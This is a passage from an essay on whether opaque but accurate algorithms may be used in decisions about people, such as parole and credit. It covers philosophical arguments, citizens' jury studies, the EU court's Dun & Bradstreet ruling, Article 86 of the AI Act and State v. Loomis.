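The catch is less serious than it looks, because a bank may know that it can properly consider income and debts but must not consider race, without knowing how much weight to give each debt. Machine learning can help with the weights, and an explanation can reveal whether race affected the output. Robbins's example of a harmless algorithm is also doubtful. Cortis analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and Robbins reports that it recognises 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators. He says that if it misses a case, the patient is no worse off than without it,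 but operators who come to depend on it may listen less carefully.

Buijsman agrees that what matters is whether someone can explain the decision, and proposes keeping opaque algorithms out of decisions that need explaining. He describes a health insurer whose algorithm approves straightforward claims. An employee examines all the others without seeing the algorithm's output. Customers need a reason only if their claim is rejected, and they can get it from the employee who rejected it.

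A parole board could use the same method. An algorithm could identify prisoners whom the board could safely release, and the board would hear all the other cases without seeing a score. This would give Carl a real hearing, but the board would have to decide without an output that was right 99% of the time. The members would also know that the algorithm had not identified Carl as safe to release, which might count against him anyway.

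### What people say they want

In 2021 van der Veer and colleagues published the results of two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors compared three imaginary systems, ranging from a less accurate one that explained its outputs to a very accurate one that didn't. They put accuracy first in two medical scenarios, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations mattered at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. Some said that explanations help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find.

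Nussberger and colleagues reported seven studies with 2,475 participants in 2022. People liked algorithms to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But in those same situations, they prioritized accuracy over interpretability when they had to choose.

Explanations don't always give people what they want, either. Smart and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and others, which found that people think about justice when algorithms make decisions about them, much as they do when humans decide. How and when people received an explanation affected whether it helped them judge if a decision was fair.

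These findings count against the claims that people always want explanations and that they only care about results. But they don't settle what institutions owe to people. Most jurors were imagining decisions about strangers and had to take the accuracy figures for granted. Someone who would choose the more accurate system for society might still want to know why it refused her.

A majority can't waive a right that belongs to somebody else. Alice can waive her own claim to hear Bob's reasons, but nine people who don't care about explanations can't waive Carl's claim to one. People's preferences matter more in Lazar's argument, because he thinks the public has to authorise the use of power. But people who authorise a system still need a way to find out whether it is doing what they agreed to.

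### What the law requires

European law already requires more than accuracy in some cases. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she was not creditworthy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data.

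The court said that giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation that worries Pamuk. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling concerns the procedure the company actually used, so a plausible argument written afterwards by a second algorithm would not satisfy it. But the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank whose employees seriously consider each application may still fall outside the rule.

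Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover more decisions of that kind. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit, employment and public benefits. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date is for the kinds of systems that Article 86 covers, so people may be unable to make much use of the article before then.

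American courts have asked for less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS although its maker kept the weights secret. The court thought it enough that Loomis could check the information about him on which the score was based. But it also required a written warning to judges about the program's limitations and ruled that the score must not be the deciding factor in a sentence. The judge has to give other reasons, so a judge who offered only the program's record, as Carl's parole board did, would not meet even this standard.
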